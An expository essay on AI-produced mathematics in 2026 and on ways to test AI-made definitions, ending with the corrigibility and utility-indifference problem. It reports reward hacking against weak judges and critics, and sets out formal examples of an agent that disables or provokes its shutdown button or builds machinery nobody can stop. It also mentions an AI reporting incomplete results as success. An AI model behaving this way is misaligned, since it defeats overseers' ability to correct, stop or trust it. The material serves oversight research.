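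Suppose that each number in the system takes 2f fractions to write down, just as a + bi takes two. In a suitable system, the prime 101 splits into f pairs of ideal factors. Choosing one factor from each pair leads to numbers of length 1, and the count grows exponentially with f. The number of points also grows exponentially, so the result depends on how the two growth rates compare. If n = 100^f points had 110^f unit distances, for example, that would be about n^1.02 unit distances however large f became. This works only if the number systems do not become too spread out as f grows, and Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to find such systems.

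The model produced a complete and correct proof in one attempt, and people at OpenAI then used the company's coding tool to improve the writing. Nine outside mathematicians later simplified the proof, as Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The original proof had to control many primes at once, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed that a single prime is enough. The nine also traced several of the proof's ideas to earlier papers, some of which the AI's paper should have cited. The proof contained no new definition, and its main novelty was to let the number systems grow without limit.

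Sawin explains that people had missed this because using any one number system and letting the set of points grow gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the same expertise could have found one in the time the nine spent studying the AI's, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

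Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof that the conjecture was true would probably have required.

Other mathematicians quickly built on the unit distance result. The simplified proof gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised this to about 1.014, according to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). The best known upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3. Senger had been stuck for years trying to lower that bound, and published the unfinished work because of the renewed interest.

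A more important consequence concerned the *sum-product conjecture*. It says that if we list the sums and the products of all pairs from any set of n numbers, at least one of the two lists has close to n² different entries. For example, the numbers from 1 to n have few different sums but many different products, while the powers of 2 have few products but many sums. Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin, Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov disproved the conjecture for real numbers in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). They say that the unit distance result inspired them to revisit using large number systems, although their construction needed much less number theory. According to Aaronson's *Archive for May, 2026*, people did almost all the work. In June, *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) treated further versions of the problem.

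This is good evidence that the AI's strategy was fruitful, because other people used it to answer a question they already had. It changed their minds about which approach was worth their time, although they didn't adopt a new concept from it.

### The Jacobian conjecture: an answer without an explanation

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, says that if a map given by polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is a nonzero constant, then polynomials can also reverse the map. Alpöge announced that it was false in a social media post that read "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx", which Monash Lens used as a headline. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the answer. The answer was a map that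 sends each point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with a little algebra. For the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

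The formulas don't explain why such a map should exist. A map of three general polynomials of degree seven has 360 coefficients to choose, but its Jacobian determinant can have up to 1,330, and all of those except the constant term must be zero. Terence Tao wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) to make the map's existence seem less miraculous, drawing on geometric explanations that others had begun to find.

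The explanation starts with multiplying polynomials. We can split x(x − 1)(x − 2) into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which of the roots 0, 1 and 2 goes with the linear factor, so multiplication sends three different pairs of factors to the same cubic. A small change to one of these pairs can't turn it into another, because the roots are too far apart. Once we fix the scale of the factors, so that we can't double one and halve the other, nearby pairs always have different products. A counterexample needs a map like this, where different points can have the same image only if they are far apart.

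The pairs must also form ordinary three-dimensional space. The factors ax + b and cx² + dx + e have five coefficients, and Tao imposes two conditions:

a²e − abd + b²c = 1 and ad + bc = 1

The first equation ensures that the linear factor and the quadratic share no root, and it fixes the scale. The second fixes the x² coefficient of the product. Together they leave three dimensions, but equations like these usually describe a shape that no polynomial change of coordinates can turn into ordinary space.

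Here it is possible. If a is not 0, then a, b and c determine d and e. If a is 0, the conditions become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1, while d and e can be anything. Tao shows that these two parts fit together smoothly and that the result is Fable's map in different coordinates. He still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation of why it works.

People supplied the explanation, and it led to more examples. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples a day after Alpöge's announcement, and Speyer with a geometric account three days after that. Gao then generalised Speyer's account to build maps that send as many points as we like to a typical point. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) instead examines which simple polynomials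 could serve as one of the map's three formulas.

By November, *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) had set out properties that every counterexample must have. Mathematicians made a similar move with polyhedra when they stopped treating the picture frame as a nuisance and began to study surfaces with tunnels. An unexplained example can evidently be fruitful if it is short enough for people to analyze.

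### A new code in the Unique Games proof

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains the best candidate for a new concept made by AI. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns large sets of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, where only remainders on division by a large prime matter. It says that even when some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1 percent is *NP-hard*. Roughly, a fast method for finding such values would also solve a huge range of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

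Earlier attempts to prove it relied on *codes*, which turn a short message into a much longer one so that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few places. The Hadamard code, for example, takes every selection of a message's digits and records whether their sum is even (0) or odd (1). For a two-digit message, the selections are neither digit, the first, the second and both, so 10 becomes 0101 and 11 becomes 0110. The encodings of any two different messages differ in exactly half their places.

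The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the day OpenAI released the proof, Moshkovitz told Aaronson that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction. Moshkovitz then spent several weeks studying the proof with Khot, other experts and an OpenAI model. The abstract for a later talk, which Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, still describes the innovation as a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test". Moshkovitz also found two smaller ingredients interesting in their own right, one of which is a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

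This judgement deserves weight because Moshkovitz could explain where attempts with the older codes had got stuck and how the new one avoids the problem. But Moshkovitz's first reaction also included some doubt about how natural the code is, since there may be another proof using a more familiar one. If someone finds that proof, the new code could turn out to be unnecessary.

Moshkovitz found the paper too badly written to read without AI help. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) says that Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, asked Claude for a better version and got one. So an AI-written paper may contain a new idea even if a supervisor can't find it.

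### Which problems suit AI?

*First Proof* tests AI systems only on proofs and offers no concrete proposal yet for measuring conjectures and definitions. For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems built by academic teams for up to 24 hours without human help. Thirty experts then graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one.

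For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution with no more than minor errors. For two others, the best attempt needed major repairs. No system made much progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry. One solution, to a problem about random processes, used a new approach that impressed the referees.

The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved one problem by adapting the proof of a similar result that the problem's author had already published, and some of these solutions copied that paper's terminology and labels without citing it. Referees often found that a solution explained the routine steps in great detail but skipped over the hardest one. The tests used the public systems of May 2026, so newer models may do better, but the results show why a solution can be correct without containing a new idea.

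Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, suggests a way to measure how much new thinking a proof requires. If an expert needs at least k bits of hints to reconstruct the proof, and takes time t once they have them, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. The first term is 2^k because an expert without the hints could try every possible series of them, and ten bits allow 1,024.

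For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that this series of hints is fairly short. Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related distance problem would need a longer series, and mathematicians later used the tools it introduced to solve many other problems. Nobody has turned this into a practical measure, but a supervisor could ask an expert to write out the hints and say which were surprising.

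In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (August 2026) considered whether language models are especially good at finding counterexamples, since most of the famous problems they had solved were of that kind. It is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some point N is the sum of three primes. Formally, N is a counterexample to the claim that beyond every point there is an odd number that is not such a sum. But nobody would describe the theorem that way, because the difficulty lies entirely in proving that the sums exist, not in finding N.

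Gowers expected the analysis to date quickly, and it did. Within four months, AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP.

### The debt left by a correct proof

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn argues that solving a problem is only part of the work. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the future work that a quick solution creates. Cohn reasons that people publish lists of open problems to suggest fruitful lines of research, and that whoever solves one is expected to help others understand the solution. Cohn had spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska then solved, and counts the solution as a gain because it opened up new work that Cohn could join.

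AI systems often give correct but messy and poorly motivated solutions that other people then have to make sense of. This can take a lot of unpleasant work, and mathematicians get less credit for it than for being the first to solve a problem. Better writing would help, but Cohn thinks no explanation is enough by itself, because people understand mathematics by questioning and reconstructing it themselves.

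Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will need years to extract its ideas. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of formal proof: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

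Number theorists had already proved many results by assuming that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the proof removes the need for that assumption. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede therefore go too far when they call the proof "an empty triumph" because it gives people no insight. But the proof's usefulness comes from a statement that Bernhard Riemann wrote down in 1859. Nobody yet knows whether the proof contains ideas that would help with anything else.

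Experts can sometimes understand an AI-made proof soon after its release, as happened with two proofs. In November the company Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used a Claude model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Within days, Aaronson pointed readers to an exposition by four computer scientists who had gone through the proof. The unit distance proof shrank to a few pages, and experts were soon using its central idea elsewhere.

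### Has anyone adopted an AI-made definition?

There seems to be no documented case of mathematicians adopting a definition or theory that an AI system invented. The Unique Games code comes closest. Experts have studied it, lectured on it and begun to write it up, but nobody seems to have used it to prove a theorem about another problem. Researchers did adopt the unit distance strategy, but it combined existing concepts. Researchers have also studied Fable's map, but people supplied the concepts that explain it.

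A clear case so soon would be surprising, because mathematicians took a long time to adopt most of the definitions that are now standard. The absence also reflects what people asked AI to do. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, points out that the best independent AI mathematics has come from working through lists of open problems, while a human mathematician usually chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. Crediting a system only for settling other people's questions does little to encourage definitions that are useful beyond the proof. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon also be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking questions, but the year's most famous results hardly tested that guess.

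## How can a supervisor test AI-made definitions and conjectures?

Mathematicians do not seem to have adopted any AI-made definition yet, so a supervisor has no past successes to learn from and must test each new definition directly. AI safety researchers have general methods for supervising work that people can't easily judge, including training on ratings, debate between models, and weak-to-strong training. All three have produced good results recently, but on tasks where the researchers could check the outcome.

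### Ratings, debate and weak-to-strong training

To train on ratings, researchers collect people's preferences, train one model to predict them, and use its predictions to reward another model. Expert ratings are expensive, so Tong and colleagues used citations instead, and their judge learned to pick the more cited of two mathematics papers about 90 percent of the time. It also picked the paper with the better review scores in 88.5 percent of pairs from a machine-learning conference, and the paper with more online attention in 86.3 percent of another set of pairs. These results don't show whether the judge recognises good work or only work that gets noticed. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) cites earlier findings that citation counts reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than the quality of the research. The judge does more than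 spot famous authors, since training still helped when Tong and colleagues matched papers by author and institution.

Two further problems with definitions are that citations arrive late and that attention itself makes people use an idea more. Suppose that definitions A and B are equally good, but a judge puts only A on a list that a thousand mathematicians read. If one reader in a hundred tries A, ten people use it and nobody uses B. Their papers then look like evidence that the judge was right to prefer A, and the next judge learns from them.

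In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this on little-known developments in science and technology. People chose the true statement 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. Questioning a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer didn't help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, possibly by chance.

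In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. Without a critic, a weaker judge rewarded solutions it found convincing, and the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Having the same model also act as a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 72.6 percent without the critic, 74.7 percent with it, and 77.3 percent when an answer key replaced the judge, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap.

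Weak-to-strong training imitates a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the steps. Researchers train a small model on correct answers, then train a large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included. They also train a copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could have done. The measure of success is

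performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 15/20, or 0.75, of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for better ways to train a strong student model with a weaker teacher. On a task about which chatbot replies people prefer, the agents recovered 0.97 of the performance gap between the two models in five days, while two researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. A student can also do worse than its teacher when the test material differs from the training material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*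 (2025) reports this for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. A teacher trained on the history of mathematics would face the same difficulty with AI-made definitions unlike anything in that history.

All of these experiments needed known correct answers, if only to measure how well the method had worked. A new definition has no such answer. If two debaters in 1906 had argued over Fréchet's rival definitions of compactness, nobody could have said which debater should win. A supervisor does better to look for tests whose results can be checked now, and to use models to run them.

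### Trial adoption

One such test is to act as if mathematicians had already adopted the definition and see what happens to proofs they already care about. It could work as follows:

1. Pick 200 proofs at random from the area the definition is meant for, all written by other people before it existed.
2. Have an AI system rewrite them using the definition, with Lean checking the results.
3. Have the same system spend the same effort shortening the original proofs without the definition.
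4. Compare how many proofs became shorter, how many the system could not convert, and how many theorems now cover more cases.

The comparison matters because a good AI prover will shorten many proofs anyway. If 60 proofs become shorter with the definition and 48 without it, only about 12 of the improvements are due to the definition. The supervisor should also subtract the length of the definition and of the basic facts needed to use it from the total length saved.

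Mathlib's contributors do something like this whenever they revise the library. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) notes that logical coherence is only one of many properties people want from such a library. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes how contributors maintain some of the others. Programs called *linters* warn authors about common pitfalls, and other tools help reviewers sort incoming work. When contributors replace something, a *deprecation* system keeps the old name working for a while and warns users to switch, so people can try a new definition without breaking everyone's work at once. Lean also shows which existing proofs fail under the new definition.

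Division by zero is an example of what contributors weigh up. Mathlib defines x/0 as 0, which looks odd but makes (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c true for every c, so nobody has to show first that c isn't 0. The rule a/a = 1 still requires a to be nonzero. Counting symbols would show that the convention saves work, but it wouldn't show that a newcomer might misread a theorem about 1/x.

People have therefore tried trial adoption in practice, but nobody seems to have run it as an experiment with a comparison like the one in step 3. Its results could mislead. Existing proofs and automatic tools suit the definitions people already use, which puts new ones at a disadvantage. Groupoids might have done badly, because for decades they were better at reorganising subjects than at solving old problems. Fréchet's definitions would have done no better or worse than the older ones on any proof written in 1906,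 so some of the proofs should come from more general settings.

A supervisor can test a conjecture by assuming it is true and counting the open questions it would settle. A false conjecture can also do well on this test, because every statement follows from a false assumption. If a conjecture seems to settle everything, the supervisor should first suspect that it is false.

### Backtesting

Backtesting means predicting which ideas will succeed from only what people knew at a past date, then checking the predictions against what happened. For definitions, a supervisor could list every new concept in one year's issues of several journals, including concepts nobody used again. A model trained only on older texts would rank the concepts by predicted use, and the supervisor would compare the ranking with their actual later use.

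Nobody seems to have done this for mathematical concepts, but Mao (2026) tried it on astronomy research questions in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*. Several methods each produced 125 questions from papers published before 2021. A language model then judged whether papers from 2021 to 2026 had taken up each question, answered it, or refuted the claim behind it.

| How the questions arose | Taken up | Answered | Claim refuted |
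|---|---|---|---|
| Template applied to random claims | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 wrote them from abstracts | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| A program found conflicting abstracts and GPT-4.1 phrased the conflict as a question | 74% | 39% | 13% |

Later papers took up GPT-4.1's own questions most often, but those questions were so broad that almost any new work touched on them. Later papers answered them hardly more often than the random questions, and answered questions about a specific conflict much more often. A backtest of definitions could go wrong in the same way if it rewarded vague concepts that many papers mention but few use in a proof.

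The outcomes were also hard to judge. Two people who labelled the same sample of questions had a kappa of only 0.17, so they agreed little more than chance would predict. The strongest models agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.60, which would have looked reassuring without the human comparison. Counting how many later proofs depend on a definition would avoid some of this difficulty.

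The model must also not have been trained on the later results. GPT-4.1 was trained on many of the later papers, and according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to act as if it were in an earlier period doesn't reliably remove the later information. Researchers have therefore begun to train models only on old texts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one trained on English texts published before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can make later discoveries, such as the one in Turing's 1936 paper on computability.

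For now, talkie is a poor judge of mathematics. When Levine and colleagues showed it examples of computer programs, it could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. Its training texts also leave out most of the French and German papers in which mathematicians developed compactness and ideals. Some facts from after its cutoff have also leaked in, including the existence of the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to detect such leaks by questioning a model about 2,344 historical events, some from after its cutoff. A supervisor could test for mathematical leaks by asking a model with a 1930 cutoff what an ultrafilter is. A correct answer would suggest a leak, since Cartan introduced the idea in 1937.

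More recent definitions may be easier to test. *SciTBERT* (2026) is a family of 13 models of scientific and technical text, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained only on documents available by the end of that year. These models fill in missing words and can't discuss a definition, but researchers could use them to build a scoring rule and test it on concepts from, say, 2015. It also makes sense to have models trained on old texts rank ideas rather than write about them. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that such models did best when scored on the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, but fell well behind commercial models when they had to write their own.

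Even a clean backtest measures what mathematicians did, which isn't quite the same as what was worth doing. Far more of them worked with Dedekind's ideals than with Kronecker's methods, so a model that predicted use perfectly would reproduce that imbalance. *IdeaTaste* has a similar limitation. It tested AI proposals based on literature up to the end of 2025, and they matched the ideas in 2026 papers only about 18 percent as well as those papers matched one another. But a proposal that matches none of those papers could still be good.

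*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the strongest evidence comes from predictions recorded before anyone knows the result. Mao froze 200 questions on 17 August 2026 to score against papers from 2027 to 2030. A supervisor could record rankings of this year's AI-made definitions and score them the same way. The scores would show which judges to trust later, though they would come too late for this year's decisions.

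### Comparison with close variants

It is often easier to see what a definition achieves by changing it slightly. Suppose someone proposes the usual definition of a prime, and we compare it with one version that also counts 1 and another that leaves out 2:

| Theorem | Usual definition | Also counting 1 | Leaving out 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from order | True | False: 6 = 2 · 3 = 1 · 2 · 3 | False: 6 is not a product of odd primes |
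| Exactly p − 1 of the numbers from 1 to p share no factor above 1 with p | True | False for p = 1 | True |
| If p divides ab, then it divides a or b | True | True | True |
| Quadratic reciprocity | Must exclude 2 | Must exclude 1 and 2 | No exception needed |

Each change affects different theorems. Leaving out 2 makes reciprocity slightly neater but breaks unique factorisation, which matters far more. The third theorem doesn't distinguish between the versions. A supervisor can read this table without predicting how number theory will develop, but someone must still choose the theorems and decide which of them matter.

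The test also reveals a weakness in Lipton's special primes, which require p, p + 2 and p + 4 all to be prime. With p + 6 in place of p + 4, the primes 5, 11, 17 and 41 all qualify, and mathematicians expect that infinitely many others do. Changing one digit turns a definition that only 3 satisfies into one that raises a serious open question, so an author who picked p + 4 probably hadn't explored the alternatives.

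In one historical example of such a comparison, Dedekind's choice of which numbers to count as integers kept unique factorisation for ideals, while the obvious choice lost it. But nobody seems to have run the comparison as a controlled test on new definitions. A supervisor who tries it should get variants from several sources and hide the surrounding text, which can make any version look natural. Comparing what can be proved with each variant is also safer than asking a model which one looks best.

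If the author of a definition also writes the variants it is compared with, the author may deliberately make them weak. And if the underlying idea is pointless, even the best of ten variants will be pointless, so winning the comparison shows only that the author made sensible choices about the details.

### Critics with something to prove

A debate about whether a definition is "natural" could go on forever. It becomes more useful if the critic has to produce something that others can check. There are at least three possibilities:

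- an object that fits the definition but plainly shouldn't, or should fit but doesn't
- a proof that the definition covers almost nothing of interest
- a rival definition that proves the same theorems more simply, or covers important cases that the original misses

In Lipton's story, the visiting professor's request for a nonconstant function would have led directly to the second kind of objection. The proof takes a few lines and would have spared the student from writing a thesis. A critic with the same task could have refuted the HypothesiX conjecture about twin primes by trying 2,310 instead of 30 or 210.

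*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming and logic problems with known answers. Critics helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Useful criticisms typically gave a specific input on which a program failed. With the critics' help, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. The first criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

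Requiring a checkable objection should help with another problem, which Kenton and colleagues found in early runs. Their critic learned to win almost every time by writing long criticisms, which impressed the judge, so they had to limit criticisms to 150 words. A counterexample in Lean is valid or invalid regardless of how much the critic writes about it. Rival definitions are harder to assess, and would have to go through trial adoption themselves.

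Nobody appears to have tested critics on new definitions. The main danger is reading too much into a critic's failure to find a flaw, since the critic may not be very good. An author can also respond to a counterexample by monster-barring, which means redefining terms to exclude it, so a supervisor should record each repair and ask whether it does anything besides answer the last objection. A conjecture can still have value after someone finds a counterexample, as Behrend's refutation showed.

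Several critics are better than one if they work separately. When Carro and colleagues had groups of similar model judges discuss a question, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. This happened even when the judges in the correct minority had reported more confidence.

### Explaining the idea without the AI

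The remaining test is whether people can understand the idea and use it themselves. An expert studies the AI's work for a fixed time, with whatever help they like, then teaches the definition to a few colleagues without the AI. Someone else, who has not seen the AI's examples, sets problems that the definition should help solve. A comparison group spends the same time learning the best existing method and tries the same problems.

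Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose in *Mathematics of the Future* that universities rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when they hire and train mathematicians, because papers alone no longer show ability. The same activities can show whether anyone understands an idea. Mathematicians already learn this informally from seminars, but no one seems to have run a controlled test of an AI-made definition.

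The problems are essential, because colleagues could easily leave a good lecture with only a feeling of understanding.

This test takes a lot of resources, and its result depends on the teacher. A gifted lecturer might make a mediocre definition seem useful, while a deep idea might take longer to learn than the experiment allows, as Thurston's geometrization conjecture would have. The test also measures only what people can do with an idea. A definition that helps AI provers but baffles people would fail, and whether it should fail depends on whether the supervisor agrees with Thurston that the purpose of mathematics is human understanding.

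### How to spend limited expert time

Nobody can teach a thousand definitions to a thousand groups of colleagues. The cheaper tests have to come first, and simple arithmetic shows how good they need to be. Suppose that an AI system writes 1,000 definitions, of which 10 are fruitful, and an expert needs a day to study each one. The numbers are invented:

| Screen | Fruitful ones that pass | Others that pass | Total | Expert days per fruitful definition |
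|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Passes 80% of fruitful ones and 20% of others | 8 | 198 | 206 | 26 |
| Passes 60% of fruitful ones and 40% of others | 6 | 396 | 402 | 67 |

About 96 percent of the definitions that pass even the better screen aren't fruitful. An expert with 50 days to spare would study about two fruitful definitions on average with the better screen, compared with 0.7 with the worse screen and 0.5 with none. A screen can therefore be well worth having, but a supervisor can't rely on it to decide which definitions to adopt.

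Two tests can do much better than one if they make different mistakes. If 10 of 1,000 definitions are fruitful, and each test passes 80 percent of the fruitful ones and 20 percent of the rest, with unrelated errors, then about 46 definitions pass both tests, including 6.4 fruitful ones on average. An expert who takes a day to judge each definition then needs only about seven days for each fruitful one. But if both tests reject the same unfamiliar ideas and pass the same fluently written but unfruitful ones, the second test removes nothing more. Two language models that read the same text are likely to share many of their mistakes. Trial adoption and a search for counterexamples probably share fewer, so it makes sense to combine those before calling in an expert.

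Every extra screen also loses some fruitful definitions. The better single screen rejects 794 definitions, two of which are fruitful. An expert who rechecked the rejects would need nearly 400 days for each fruitful one found, which would be a terrible use of their time. But storing the rejects costs almost nothing, and an AI system can test them again when circumstances change, such as when mathematicians start to study a more general kind of space. This requires someone to save the rejects, and Ding and colleagues found that only 38 percent of 24 AI research systems released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run.

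The evidence on how often rejected ideas turn out well is mixed. Wen and colleagues' agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Agents that were each given a different starting direction did better than agents that chose their own, which soon converged on a few popular approaches. But those agents could measure their progress quickly, so a bad idea wasted little time. In *IdeaTaste*, the experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that a strange idea is not necessarily a good one that people overlooked.

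A supervisor should also give some low-scoring definitions a fair chance, to find out whether the screen works. If mathematicians see only the high-scoring definitions, they can use only those, and the screen will seem to have been right. One remedy is to choose 20 high-scoring and 20 low-scoring definitions at random and present them all in the same way, without their scores. Both groups then get the same attention, so any difference in later use is evidence of how well the screen works. Few if any of the 40 would become important, so the comparison would have to rely on modest signs of use, such as whether anyone outside the project uses them to prove a theorem.

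## What changes when the theory is about AI safety?

Mathematicians can usually take a long time to find out whether a definition is good without doing much harm. Topologists used the limit-point definition of compactness for a couple of decades and lost little by it. A definition of safe behaviour for an AI system is riskier, because developers might rely on it to decide whether to release a powerful system, and discover what it left out only after the release.

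Some safety research can't begin without such definitions. Researchers have to decide what "letting people switch it off" means before they can prove that an AI system will do so, or measure how often it does. Is it enough that the system doesn't resist, or must it also tell people when the switch is broken? The words "agent" and "goal" raise similar questions. Work on these questions is part of *conceptual alignment research*, where *alignment* means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

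### An agent that accepts correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. Such a system should tolerate being changed or switched off, avoid deceiving its programmers, repair or report broken safety measures, and create only agents that are also corrigible. We should not expect an agent that maximises a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a score, to be corrigible by default. Switching the agent off usually leads to a lower score, so it has a reason to resist.

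Soares and colleagues studied a small version of the problem. An agent takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent then takes a second action. The programmers have a utility function N for the agent's normal task, which may contain mistakes, and another, S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one utility function that meets five requirements:

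1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises N.

The obvious method is to score the agent on its normal task (N) if nobody presses the button and on shutting down (S) if someone does. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its normal task and there is a 50 percent chance of a press. If shutting down earns 2 points, the agent expects 6 on average, so it would do better to give up 1 point to disable the button and keep 9. If shutting down earns 20 points, the agent would do better to provoke the programmers into pressing the button. A reward of 10 removes both incentives, but it would have to be adjusted whenever the score the agent expects from its normal task changes.

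A technique called *utility indifference*, which Armstrong (2010) had proposed, adjusts the reward automatically. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

E is expected value. The first term compensates the agent for the normal utility it has lost, and the second cancels what it expected to get from S. The agent's expected score after action a is therefore E[N | no press, a], whether or not anyone presses the button.

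Soares and colleagues proved that this agent acts to maximise S once someone presses the button. Before that, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises N and believes nobody will press it. It also won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. These theorems seem to satisfy every requirement except the fourth.

### Correct theorems about the wrong thing

The fourth requirement fails because of the correction. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and it is slightly easier to write software that ignores shutdown commands:

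| | Machinery obeys shutdown commands | Machinery ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| N if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| S if someone presses it | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if someone presses it | 99 | 100 |

To gain one point, the agent chooses the machinery that nobody can stop. A bigger penalty would not help, because the correction would grow to match it.

The second and third requirements fail too. Suppose N gives the agent 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected score is 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so E[N | no press] rises to 10, and the agent builds the arm. If someone else had built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would have an incentive to remove it.

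This doesn't contradict the theorem about manipulation, which covers only actions that lower E[N | no press], because building the arm raises it. Soares and colleagues had warned that their formal condition did not cover every kind of manipulation.

A proof assistant could confirm all of these theorems, and the formula correctly expresses the intended property, indifference to the button. But indifference turned out not to make an agent corrigible. An AI system that wrote the same paper could have stopped after the first few theorems and reported success, and a supervisor who checked only the proofs would have agreed.

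The failures were easy to verify once Soares and colleagues had thought of the right examples. It was harder to settle how much normal utility an agent should give up to keep its successors under control. An agent that gives up none produces the result in the table. One willing to give up any amount could use its resources to check repeatedly that it can still shut down. A theorem can't determine the right amount between these extremes, because that depends on what people want from the agent.

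Later researchers made different choices. One formulation keeps only three requirements: the agent shuts down on command, doesn't try to cause or prevent the command, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Other researchers distinguished the incentives more finely. They confirmed that indifference removes an agent's incentive to control the shutdown command, but found that the agent may still have no reason to maintain equipment it needs only for shutting down.

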